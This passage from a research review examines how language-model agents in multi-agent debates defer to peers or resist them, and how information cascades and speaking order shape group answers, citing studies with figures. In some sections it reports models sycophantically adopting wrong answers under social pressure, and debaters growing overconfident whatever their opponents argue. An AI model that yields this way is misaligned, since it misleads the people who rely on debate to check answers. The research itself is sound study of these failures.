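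Other models vary widely in how often they change their answers without seeing anyone else's. On disputed questions from MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% after it saw its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to switch. How often it switched during a debate would therefore be a misleading measure of its deference.

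Instability does not explain all the switching, though, since GPT-4o still changed 29% of its stable answers after seeing its peers' choices. Hao and colleagues also found that wrong agents switched to the right answer more often than right agents switched to a wrong one. They compared agents that started out right with agents that started out wrong and had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 24% of the right agents adopted a wrong answer and 33% of the wrong agents adopted the right one. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 32% and 40%.

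The agents thus had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but reading arguments didn't improve it. The arguments made agents about eight points more likely to switch answers, whether they had started out right or wrong, so the gap between the two groups' switching rates stayed at eight or nine points. If the agents had weighed the arguments well, that gap should have widened.

### Arguments with and without substance

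Hao and colleagues also varied what a single peer said in favour of a wrong answer. They presented the right answer as the model's own and had the peer support the wrong one in four ways. It stated its choice, asserted that the choice was correct, added generic text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, or gave a plausible but flawed argument about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

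| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible flawed argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic text contains no evidence about the question, so adding it to a wrong answer shouldn't make the answer more convincing. But GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer 13 points more often with the generic text than with the bare assertion, which looks like overweighting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at least responded sensibly. It switched less often when the text was added, perhaps because a peer that writes at length without solving anything probably has no good argument.

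The flawed arguments persuaded all three models more than any other version did. A specific argument usually deserves more weight than a bare assertion, so this result alone is not evidence that the models give opposing arguments too much weight. Their failure to find the flaw was as much a failure of reasoning as of firmness, and a rule telling them to resist pressure would not help them find it.

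The overall difference between GPT-4o and the other two models is probably exaggerated. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving up correct answers, and the researchers gave the same cases to the other models. Models with different weak points would look firmer on these cases even if they were just as easy to persuade overall.

### Models that hardly move

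The best evidence of stubbornness in recent models comes from Qian, whose committees kept their initial option in more than 90% of comparisons. This figure includes members who agreed with one another from the start and so had no rival answer to adopt. Qian therefore ran a supplementary experiment with pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' open model Inkling. At a chosen point, Qian privately instructed one member to oppose the other's central conclusion.

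The opposition reduced the share of the other member's replies that expressed strong agreement from 50% to 6%. But members changed their option in only 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate continued normally. Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement 5.5 out of 7 after reading the opposing argument, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler text. Inkling's rating barely changed.

Qian also found that models gave an answer a much higher probability once they had chosen it. Before the debate, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 46% to the option it then chose, and this rose to 93% once its answer was in the prompt. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Some of the increase may have another cause, because the models reasoned before they chose but not when Qian measured these probabilities. But the increase resembles the choice-supportive bias in the latitude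 experiment, and it suggests that newer models still have that bias.

On opinion questions, however, Bayes' rule sets no standard for how much these models should have changed their answers. A model that thinks university matters equally for boys and girls has little reason to change its mind because its partner, as instructed, argues the opposite.

Debaters with assigned sides can be even less likely to lose confidence when they face opposing arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) staged 60 debates on policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing any opposition, and rose to 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates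 were above 75%, although their chances of winning should add up to 100%.

Confidence also rose when the models had no reason to think they were better than their opponents. Average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% in debates between copies of one model, and from 50.0% to 57.1% when the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. New evidence can change a rational debater's confidence in any one debate, but the debater's average confidence over many debates should stay the same.

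Part of the increase in confidence may come from the design, because each model made its estimate after reading its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Confidence in winning also differs from belief in a conclusion, since a model can expect to win with a case it would not accept as true. Prasad and Nguyen's finding is therefore compatible with overweighting in peer debate, but it suggests a different problem for judged debate. Irving and colleagues' debaters resign when they no longer expect to change the judge's mind, and a debater that grows more confident whatever its opponent argues may never resign.

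### Whether preference training causes the yielding

Researchers often blame capitulation on preference training, in which developers reward a model for responses that people like. Kumaran and colleagues say this may partly explain the overweighting they found. But they would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and they would not expect seeing its own answer to make it so reluctant to switch. They suggest testing models without this training.

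In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) ran a test of this kind, but they counted changed answers instead of comparing confidence with Bayes' rule. In each of four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model that developers made from it. They used only humanities questions on which a model, answering alone, assigned the right answer a probability above 80%. They then added responses from three other models to the prompt, all arguing for the same wrong answer.

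The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer. In the first pair of columns, the arguments appeared in a user's message as the views of three named models. In the second pair, the same text appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

| Family | Named peers, base | Named peers, chat | Own replies, base | Own replies, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
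| Mistral | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

The base and chat figures come from quite different sets of questions, because the base models passed the confidence test on only 189 to 315 questions and the chat models passed it on 359 to 400. When Kumarappan and Mujoo used only the questions that both versions had passed, and added a condition with anonymous peers, the base model switched at least as often as the chat model in 10 of 12 comparisons. The tendency to switch evidently exists before preference training. Later training can reduce it sharply, as in Gemma, or increase it, as in Mistral's response to named peers.

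A base model predicts how a text will continue, and a text in which three speakers have all argued for A will probably continue with A, so the model's answer may reveal little about how it would weigh evidence. The chat models had also gone through supervised training on example responses, so comparing them with base models cannot isolate the effect of preference training. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a mathematical analysis in which Shapira and colleagues (2026) conclude that preference training amplifies a tendency already present in the base model. The two findings conflict only over how training changes the tendency, which seems to vary by model family.

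Switching when three peers agree is not necessarily overweighting either, since agreement among independent peers can outweigh an agent's own confidence. But another result from the Llama chat model is hard to justify. The model switched in 36% of cases when the three arguments appeared without names, and in 81% when a closing sentence stated that all three perspectives agreed. That sentence should have had no effect, because the agreement was already plain from the arguments.

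The same model did respond to the quality of arguments, at least when they came from named peers. It switched in 76% of cases after persuasive arguments and in 30% after deliberately weak ones. When the weak arguments appeared as its own earlier replies, it switched in 93%. As in the latitude experiment, text that the prompt presents as the model's own has unusual influence. In a real debate, this influence usually protects an agent's first answer. But once an agent has repeated a peer's mistake, the next prompt presents that mistake as the agent's own view.

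### Why the results differ

Kumaran and colleagues did find that models give opposing advice too much weight, but they tested models from 2024 and early 2025 under particular conditions. The most important condition was whether a model could see its first answer. Models that could not see it were usually swayed far too easily, whereas the two Gemma models were close to the Bayesian standard when they could. Since agents in most peer debates can see their own answers, the ratio of 2.58 overstates how easily such models would capitulate there. GPT-4o is an exception, and an important one because many debate experiments have used it or its smaller version.

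The tasks also called for different skills. In the latitude experiment, the model had to answer immediately and could recall only roughly where a city was. In the medical, legal and investment scenarios, the prompt gave probabilities, and the models reasoned step by step to calculate an answer. That may be why several of them, including GPT-4o, were more cautious there. On opinion questions, a model has no fact to check its answer against, and its first answer is as good a guide as any later one.

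Advice and argument also need separate treatment. A model can use a stated accuracy to decide how much weight to give a bare answer, and only the advice experiments allow an exact comparison with Bayes' rule. An argument comes with no stated accuracy, so the model has to judge whether each step is right. A model that cannot do this may give too much weight to a bad argument and too little to a good one in the same debate.

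Newer models are not consistently firmer. The committees that used GPT-5.6 hardly moved, but they discussed only opinions. In Hao and colleagues' results on the same 4,900 exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched 22% of its stable answers to match a peer, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 39% for Qwen3-Plus. However, each figure covers only the questions on which that model's own copies disagreed. In a more direct test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus faced the same three-to-one majority for a wrong answer in 14,055 cases, and Qwen3-Plus was only about two percentage points less likely to give up its right answer. Neither comparison measured whether the models changed their confidence more than they should have. The evidence therefore supports designing protocols for debaters that might give opposing arguments too much weight, but not assuming that every current model does.

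### How to measure it on current models

The missing experiment would use real peers and factual questions with known answers. Researchers would first ask a model each question many times to measure its confidence, which works even if the developer keeps the model's probabilities secret. They would then show the model a peer's response and measure its confidence again the same way.

Bayes' rule is hard to apply directly to an argument, but when the correct answers are known, a model's confidence can be compared with its accuracy. Suppose a model's first answer was right in 56% of all the cases in which it was about 75% sure and a peer argued for a different answer. Its confidence in that first answer should then average 56% after it reads the arguments. An average of 30% would show that the model gave the arguments too much weight, and an average of 70% would show that it gave them too little.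 With 1,000 independent cases, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about three points.

Errors can cancel out in an average, so the researchers would also need to check each confidence level separately. For example, among the cases where the model ended up 30% confident in its first answer, that answer should have been right about 30% of the time. A model that fell for bad arguments and ignored good ones would fail this check even if its overall average was perfect.

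Researchers should ask the model the same questions with its first answer visible, hidden, or attributed to someone else, and with peers that do or do not give reasons. Including peers that agree with the model would show whether it overweights opposition in particular. Asking the model to answer again with no peer involved would measure how often its answer changes anyway. The model should be free to reason as it would in an actual debate, and the researchers should choose the questions before they know which ones any model gets wrong under pressure.

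## How early answers can sweep a group

When agents answer one after another, an early mistake can spread to everyone who speaks later. An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each agent ignores its own evidence and follows those before it. Cascades can form even among agents that weigh evidence perfectly, and they start sooner when agents give earlier answers too much weight.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose that 99 tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the initial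 odds and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Nobody in this queue reasons badly. But if the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of one tip for each restaurant. The third person's own tip was for B, so she would have gone there, and so would everyone after her. Banerjee calls the harm the second person does to the others a herd externality.

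### The model, agent by agent

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a queue settles on the wrong choice. In their simplest model, two answers are equally likely to be right at the start. Each agent receives a private signal that points to the right answer with probability *p*. It sees all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them, and then chooses once. With *p* = 0.7, the queue runs like this:

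1. The first agent follows its signal and is right 70% of the time.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. If they agreed, the third agent copies them whatever its own signal.
4. After two matching choices, the fourth agent knows that the third would have copied in any case. It learns nothing new and copies too, as does everyone after it.

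Bayes' rule justifies the copying in step 3. Suppose the first two agents chose A and the third agent's signal points to B. The second agent's choice is weak evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. That agent picks A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if A is right, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if A is wrong. The odds in favour of A are therefore

0.7/0.3 × 0.85/0.65 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.31

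so A has a 57% chance of being right, and the third agent should copy, though only just.

After two agents, a right cascade has started with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. Otherwise the next pair starts again. The probability that the queue eventually falls into a wrong cascade is

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)] ≈ 0.25

Nine agents that speak in turn therefore end with a wrong majority about 25% of the time, compared with about 10% for nine independent votes. The same formula gives these results for other signals:

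| Accuracy of each signal | Wrong cascade | Wrong majority in nine independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 27% |
| 70% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.1% |

Adding more agents would hardly help. If each agent's signal is correct 70% of the time, the chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is about 0.04%, so later agents' signals almost never affect the outcome.

### What overweighting adds

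Suppose each agent gives a predecessor's choice slightly more weight than its own signal. The second agent now copies the first agent's choice when it conflicts with its own signal, instead of tossing a coin. The third agent sees two matching choices and copies them. The cascade therefore starts with the first speaker, and the whole group is right exactly as often as that speaker, 70% of the time.

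The extra weight can be tiny, because the evidence in step 2 is exactly balanced. An agent in a queue also has no earlier answer of its own. Kumaran and colleagues' models overweighted opposing advice most in a similar condition, when the prompt hid their first answers.

Bikhchandani and colleagues get the same outcome from perfect reasoners when the first agent's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's. The second agent then does best to copy the first, and so does everyone after it. From the third agent on, everyone would be better off if the first agent were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second agent would then use its own signal. Agents that overweight earlier answers give any first speaker the same influence, even if it is no more accurate than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group may do better if its best-informed members decide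 last, since they trust their own evidence enough to break a wrong cascade.

### The brake in human groups

In a laboratory experiment by Anderson and Holt (1997), participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using, after seeing one private draw and all earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made copying rational. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in such experiments reason by Bayes' rule. They found little sign of it, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

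Later work confirmed that people tend to trust their own signal too much. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average participant contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A perfect reasoner would do so at any odds above even.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis on mostly the same data, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, but they used the true reliability, which lowered the threshold to a 61% chance that a participant's own signal was wrong, or about 1.6 to 1. Participants still had a moderate bias toward their own signal. They contradicted it in 60% of the cases where that was the better choice, and followed it in 92% of the cases where following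 it was better.

It costs the individual some accuracy but helps the group. Take the queue with 70% signals and suppose that agents contradict their own signal only at odds above 2 to 1. When the second agent disagrees with the first, it faces even odds and keeps its own answer, so its choice now always reveals its signal. A third agent that disagrees with two matching predecessors faces odds of 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, or 2.33 to 1, and joins them. A wrong cascade therefore needs two wrong signals in the same pair:

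0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.16

The threshold of 1.6 to 1 gives the same result. The next table compares the rules for an agent whose signal conflicts with a single predecessor's choice:

| What the agent does | Group ends up wrong |
|---|---|
| Copies the predecessor | 30% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% |
| Keeps its own answer | 16% |

Models that capitulate would lack this brake, and people don't always have enough of it either. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which participants moved four at a time. The participants misread earlier choices so badly that they would have done much better to ignore those choices.

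### Whether language models have the brake

In the cascade task from *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the models kept to their own clue about half the time when the evidence was balanced. At the rates in the three scenarios, agents in the queue with 70% signals would end up wrong 23% to 26% of the time, about the same as agents that toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. When the evidence favoured one option by a single clue, the models chose that option in 85% to 94% of trials, and with stronger evidence they almost always did. They seem readier than people to follow the stronger evidence, but the averages aren't directly comparable with the human figures because they include trials in which the model's own clue was on the stronger side.

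Good reasoning would not prevent cascades. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, studied agents that use a language model to turn a text into an observation and then choose by Bayes' rule. They proved that such agents, acting one after another, fall into a cascade in finite time, even if they share a limited number of their private observations.

### Thirteen models in a music market

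The largest experiment on cascades among language models shows how a group's choices build on the first few, although it concerns songs, which have no right answer. It follows the Music Lab experiments of Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), who let people sample and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw nothing of others' choices. The rest entered one of several parallel "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Success was more unequal in these worlds, and hits were hard to predict.

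Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the design for 13 models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that the models could not know them from training, and showed only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It picked four of the 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided for each song whether to recommend it. Every model had 17 worlds of its own:

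- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with the titles in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

The researchers treated a song's share of recommendations in the independent world as its intrinsic appeal. They then measured how far the shares in the other worlds departed from it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

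sum over all songs of share with influence × log(share with influence / share without influence)

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because divergence grows faster than the shift it measures. For two equally appealing songs, the divergence is 0.02 if influence moves their shares to 60% and 40%, and 0.37 if it moves them to 90% and 10%. The second shift is four times as large as the first, but its divergence is 18 times as large.

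A simpler measure is how much a song's share differed from one world to another. By this measure, models that answered without a reasoning stage were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were only modestly more so.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's popularity: its appeal in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents. The table shows some of the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

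| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than appeal did for all 13 models, and under weak influence for all except GPT-5. Early and later agents are copies of the same model with similar tastes, so their choices would be somewhat alike even without influence. But if similar tastes were the whole explanation, the independent world, with its 1,440 agents, should have been the better predictor. People followed early choices that closely only when the list put popular songs first.

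Human groups also tended to recover. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half. Among humans, the later choices matched the songs' appeal more closely in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models might still have recovered in longer runs.

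More capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second could just barely be due to chance. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of the 13, so they may herd less on a task this simple. However, the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves either.

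Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is loose. People listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the agents read lyrics and recommended them. The agents also had to pick four songs by title alone, so the counts were a reasonable clue to lyrics they hadn't read. When they could pick 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained. A debater reads the whole question before it answers, so it should depend less on what others chose.

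### Predicting a cascade from a single agent

Testing one agent might be enough to predict cascades if they depend on how each agent responds to the others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with networks of 1,000 agents that all used a small Mistral model. Each agent, instructed to maximise engagement, saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too.

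The agents responded to the number of accounts that had shared a post as well as the proportion. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The content mattered most when agents had little social information. When one of three accounts had shared a post, agents shared one about the right to own a gun 82% of the time and three others at most 23% of the time. On a network where agents followed about two accounts each, the gun post spread to about 73% of agents after 1.6% had shared it at the start.

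Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each post and combination of numbers, then replaced the agents with simple random draws at the measured rates. These simulations closely matched the size of the real cascades and the points at which they took off, but simulations that ignored how many accounts an agent followed did not.

The percentages come from one small model with an unusual instruction, but the method would suit debate. Designers could test a model against every vote tally it might see in a panel, then simulate the result with little compute. They would need to use the actual panel size, since a model that resists two opponents out of ten may yield to twenty out of a hundred, and to account for repeated pressure. In Baumann and Starnini's networks, an agent that had declined to share decided again whenever more of its contacts shared. An agent with an independent 10%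 chance of giving in each round has a 41% chance of giving in within five rounds.

### Keeping early answers from spreading

The surest protection is to collect answers privately before any agent sees another's. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. The table shows what this would achieve in a panel of nine with 70% signals, if some agents answer privately and the rest then speak in turn:

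| Private answers | Majority right, if agents weigh evidence correctly | Majority right, if agents always copy the leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 82% | 78% |
| 5 | 86% | 84% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% |

Private answers help most when agents capitulate. The figures assume that agents err independently, so copies of one model would gain less.

Protocols should also hide running tallies. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, an agent needs to know only how many more predecessors chose one answer than the other, so a tally can start a cascade as easily as the full history can. Hiding the tally helps little if every message still ends with the agent's answer, because the next agent can count the answers.

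Another remedy is to show later agents the evidence earlier agents had instead of their answers. Even an agent that follows the crowd then adds its own evidence to what the group knows, and a long enough run of contrary evidence will change the group's answer. In a debate, each agent could post the calculation or passage it relied on and keep its conclusion private.

Agranov and colleagues' own experiment complicates this advice. Groups of eight people guessed for 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In every round, each person saw a new draw that matched the urn's main colour 60% of the time. Some groups saw everyone's draws, and others also saw everyone's guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, yet people who saw them were right more often. They relied on the guesses almost only when the numbers of red and green draws were close, probably because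 the totals were then hard to compare and other people's guesses helped.

Verdicts can therefore be useful alongside evidence if agents consult them only in close cases. A model that copies a verdict when the evidence is clear would lose this benefit. Agranov and colleagues also found that groups of eight did better than groups of four when everyone saw all the draws and guesses, but no better when people saw only their own draws and the others' guesses. Adding debaters may likewise help little if they exchange only answers.

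Finally, a protocol can bring in independent evidence during the discussion. A cascade is based on very few signals, so one public signal slightly less reliable than a private one is enough to make agents use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a queue of 1,000 agents whose private signals were correct 75% of the time. The queue ended in the right cascade 81% of the time without public signals, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 agents, and 98% with an average of ten. In a debate, the result of running a program or checking a source could be such a signal.

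This works only if agents treat followers as adding no evidence. An agent that counts each follower as independent evidence becomes harder to persuade as the crowd grows. If two agents had real evidence and eight copied them, that agent would treat a single contrary result as one vote against ten.

### Where debate differs from a queue

In the usual form of peer debate, all agents answer before they read one another's responses, so the first answers are already private. The same overcounting can still happen in later rounds. Suppose five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, split three to two between two answers. The majority answer then has odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% chance of being right, and the two dissenters may reasonably switch. In the next round, everyone sees five matching answers. An agent that takes these for five new pieces of evidence would calculate

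(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69

and be about 99% sure, although nobody has learned anything since the first round. A protocol could reduce this error by keeping the original three-to-two split in every prompt and marking the later answers as revisions.

Debaters can also change their minds, whereas each agent in the queue chooses only once. A first speaker that made a mistake can read an objection and withdraw its answer, which may stop a cascade before it spreads. But someone has to object, and debaters that have already switched to the first speaker's answer may no longer do so.

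The most important difference is that debaters give reasons, whereas Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that agents see only what others do. They noted that a group should move towards the right answer if its members can communicate freely and credibly. One debater with a proof that the others can check could overturn a majority of any size, but this depends on how well the others judge arguments. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reading peers' reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to switch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For agents like these, an argument works much like a vote with extra weight, and a confident early mistake can still spread through the group.

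## Does the first, the last or the loudest speaker win?

If models give way too easily, a debate might simply end with whatever answer someone gave last or most forcefully. To see when that would happen, imagine an agent that always adopts the answer it read last. This agent is hypothetical and comes from none of the studies below, but it shows how one weakness can favour different speakers:

- **Agents speak in turn and then vote.** The first speaker wins. It answers A, the second agent reads A and repeats it, and so does everyone after that.
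- **Agents answer separately, then revise at the same time.** Two agents that hold A and B swap answers, swap back in the next round, and continue for ever. In a larger group, the answer at the end of the list wins the first revision. If five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, and every prompt lists the answers in that order, the first four all read D last and adopt it.
- **Debaters keep fixed sides and a judge decides.** The last speaker wins, because the judge reads that side last.

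Having the last word helps only if someone who hasn't decided yet reads it. In a debate that ends in a vote, an agent that gives in helps whoever spoke before it.

### Speaking first in a peer debate

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested peer debates in which agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything that came before its turn. Each panel had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, for example Gemini 3 Flash and two copies of GPT-4o mini. The researchers ran ten pairings on about 800 multiple-choice questions, once with the stronger model first and once with it last.

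They then counted how often the group ended with the stronger model's answer rather than the weaker one's on questions where the two models had disagreed when tested alone. The stronger model's answer prevailed in 79.8% of these disagreements when it spoke first and in 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4%, respectively.

This effect is in the direction the hypothetical agent would produce, but it is much smaller. If everyone had copied the first speaker, the stronger model would have won every disagreement when it spoke first and none when it spoke last. In fact, it won most disagreements even when it spoke last and was outnumbered two to one.

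The two conditions also differed in how many other agents' answers a model read before giving its own. A stronger model that spoke last read two, whereas the first weaker copy to follow a stronger model read only one. Part of the 21-point difference may therefore come from the number of opposing answers rather than from speaking order.

The order effect was larger between models of similar ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version were about 8 points apart in accuracy when tested alone, and the researchers' fitted line gives an order effect of about 26 points for a gap of that size. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini were 36 points apart, which corresponds to an order effect of about 15 points on the same line.

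Accuracy again reflects only part of the change. The models disagreed on about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift in who prevailed affected roughly 9% of all answers, yet accuracy changed by only 2.3 points. In many cases neither model's answer was right, or the weaker model had been right.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to help a stronger model that has to speak last. They gave agents a personality prompt that set their agreeableness, the tendency to accommodate others, to high or low. The table shows the main results:

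| Stronger model's position and prompts | Disagreements it won | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, no personality prompt | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Last, no personality prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last, low agreeableness | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last, low agreeableness; weaker models high | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Last, high agreeableness | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Making the stronger model less agreeable recovered almost half of its lost influence and most of the lost accuracy. Also making the weaker models more agreeable increased the stronger model's influence further but lowered accuracy, presumably because the weaker models stopped defending some right answers.

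The remedy works only if the designer knows which model is stronger. A designer who knows that can let the stronger model speak first, which was slightly more accurate and needed no special prompt. The opposite prompt, which made the stronger model agreeable, had a larger effect and lowered the group's accuracy by 5.1 points. The same prompt lowered the stronger models' accuracy by only about 1.4 points when they answered alone, so most of the loss came from the debate itself.

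### The order in which agents read answers

Simultaneous revision does not get rid of order, because each prompt still has to list the other agents' answers in some sequence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, varied only that sequence. Ten copies of a model answered separately, read one another's answers and revised once. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to put the right answers at the end of the list. In another, which does not need the answer key, they put the most common answer at the end. These are some of the results on logic puzzles:

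| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Right answers last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 70.4% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

Accuracy was lower when the right answers came first than when they came last, so grouping them together does not fully explain the benefit. The smaller models were the most sensitive to order. Qwen-Plus had little room to improve on these puzzles, but it gained 4.4 points on geometry questions when the right answers came last.

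Zhang and colleagues also collected 40 right and 40 wrong responses to each of three questions and showed them to a model in different orders. The order changed the outcome, and later responses tended to win whether they were right or wrong. After 40 responses on one side, 20 on the other changed the outcome about half the time, although an agent that weighed all the responses equally would have stayed with the first 40.

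Putting the most common answer last uses this bias to push agents towards the majority. The three largest gains, of 9 to 10 points, all came where ordinary debate had done worse than a vote, and they mostly brought accuracy back to about the level of the vote. Elsewhere the method gained at most 3.6 points. The method also puts a correct minority at a further disadvantage, because it moves the minority's answers towards the front of the list.

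### Speaking last before a judge

In a judged debate with turns, the second debater has two advantages. It can answer the first debater's latest argument before the judge reads either, and nobody answers its final statement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that the second debater won more often. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with three turns per side. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 290 debates for each of the six pairings. Without bias, the second debater should win about half of the 290, and would rarely win more than 162 by chance. It won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings.

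Another feature of the experiment could produce the same result. Before choosing a side, the first debater read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the debater's own views. Debaters often switched sides to suit this description. But the actual judge was told to be objective and never adopted the described persona, so the first debater may often have chosen the side the judge found less convincing and left the more convincing one to its opponent.

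The judge had strong preferences of its own. On average, it gave the same verdict in 86% of the 12 debates on each question, whichever models were arguing. Swapping which model opened did not control for these preferences, because the opener always chose which side to argue. The experiment is therefore only moderate evidence that speaking last helps. It also can't show how much accuracy a judge would lose, because the questions had no right answers.

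### How people weigh early and late evidence

Research on people gives a better reason to expect a judge to favour the last speaker. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed a belief-adjustment model, in which a person adjusts their current belief after each new piece of evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same opposing evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one. Strong beliefs also gain less from supporting evidence, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) note in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

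In a simple version of the model, evidence has a strength *s* between 0 and 1:

after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + *s* × (1 − old belief)

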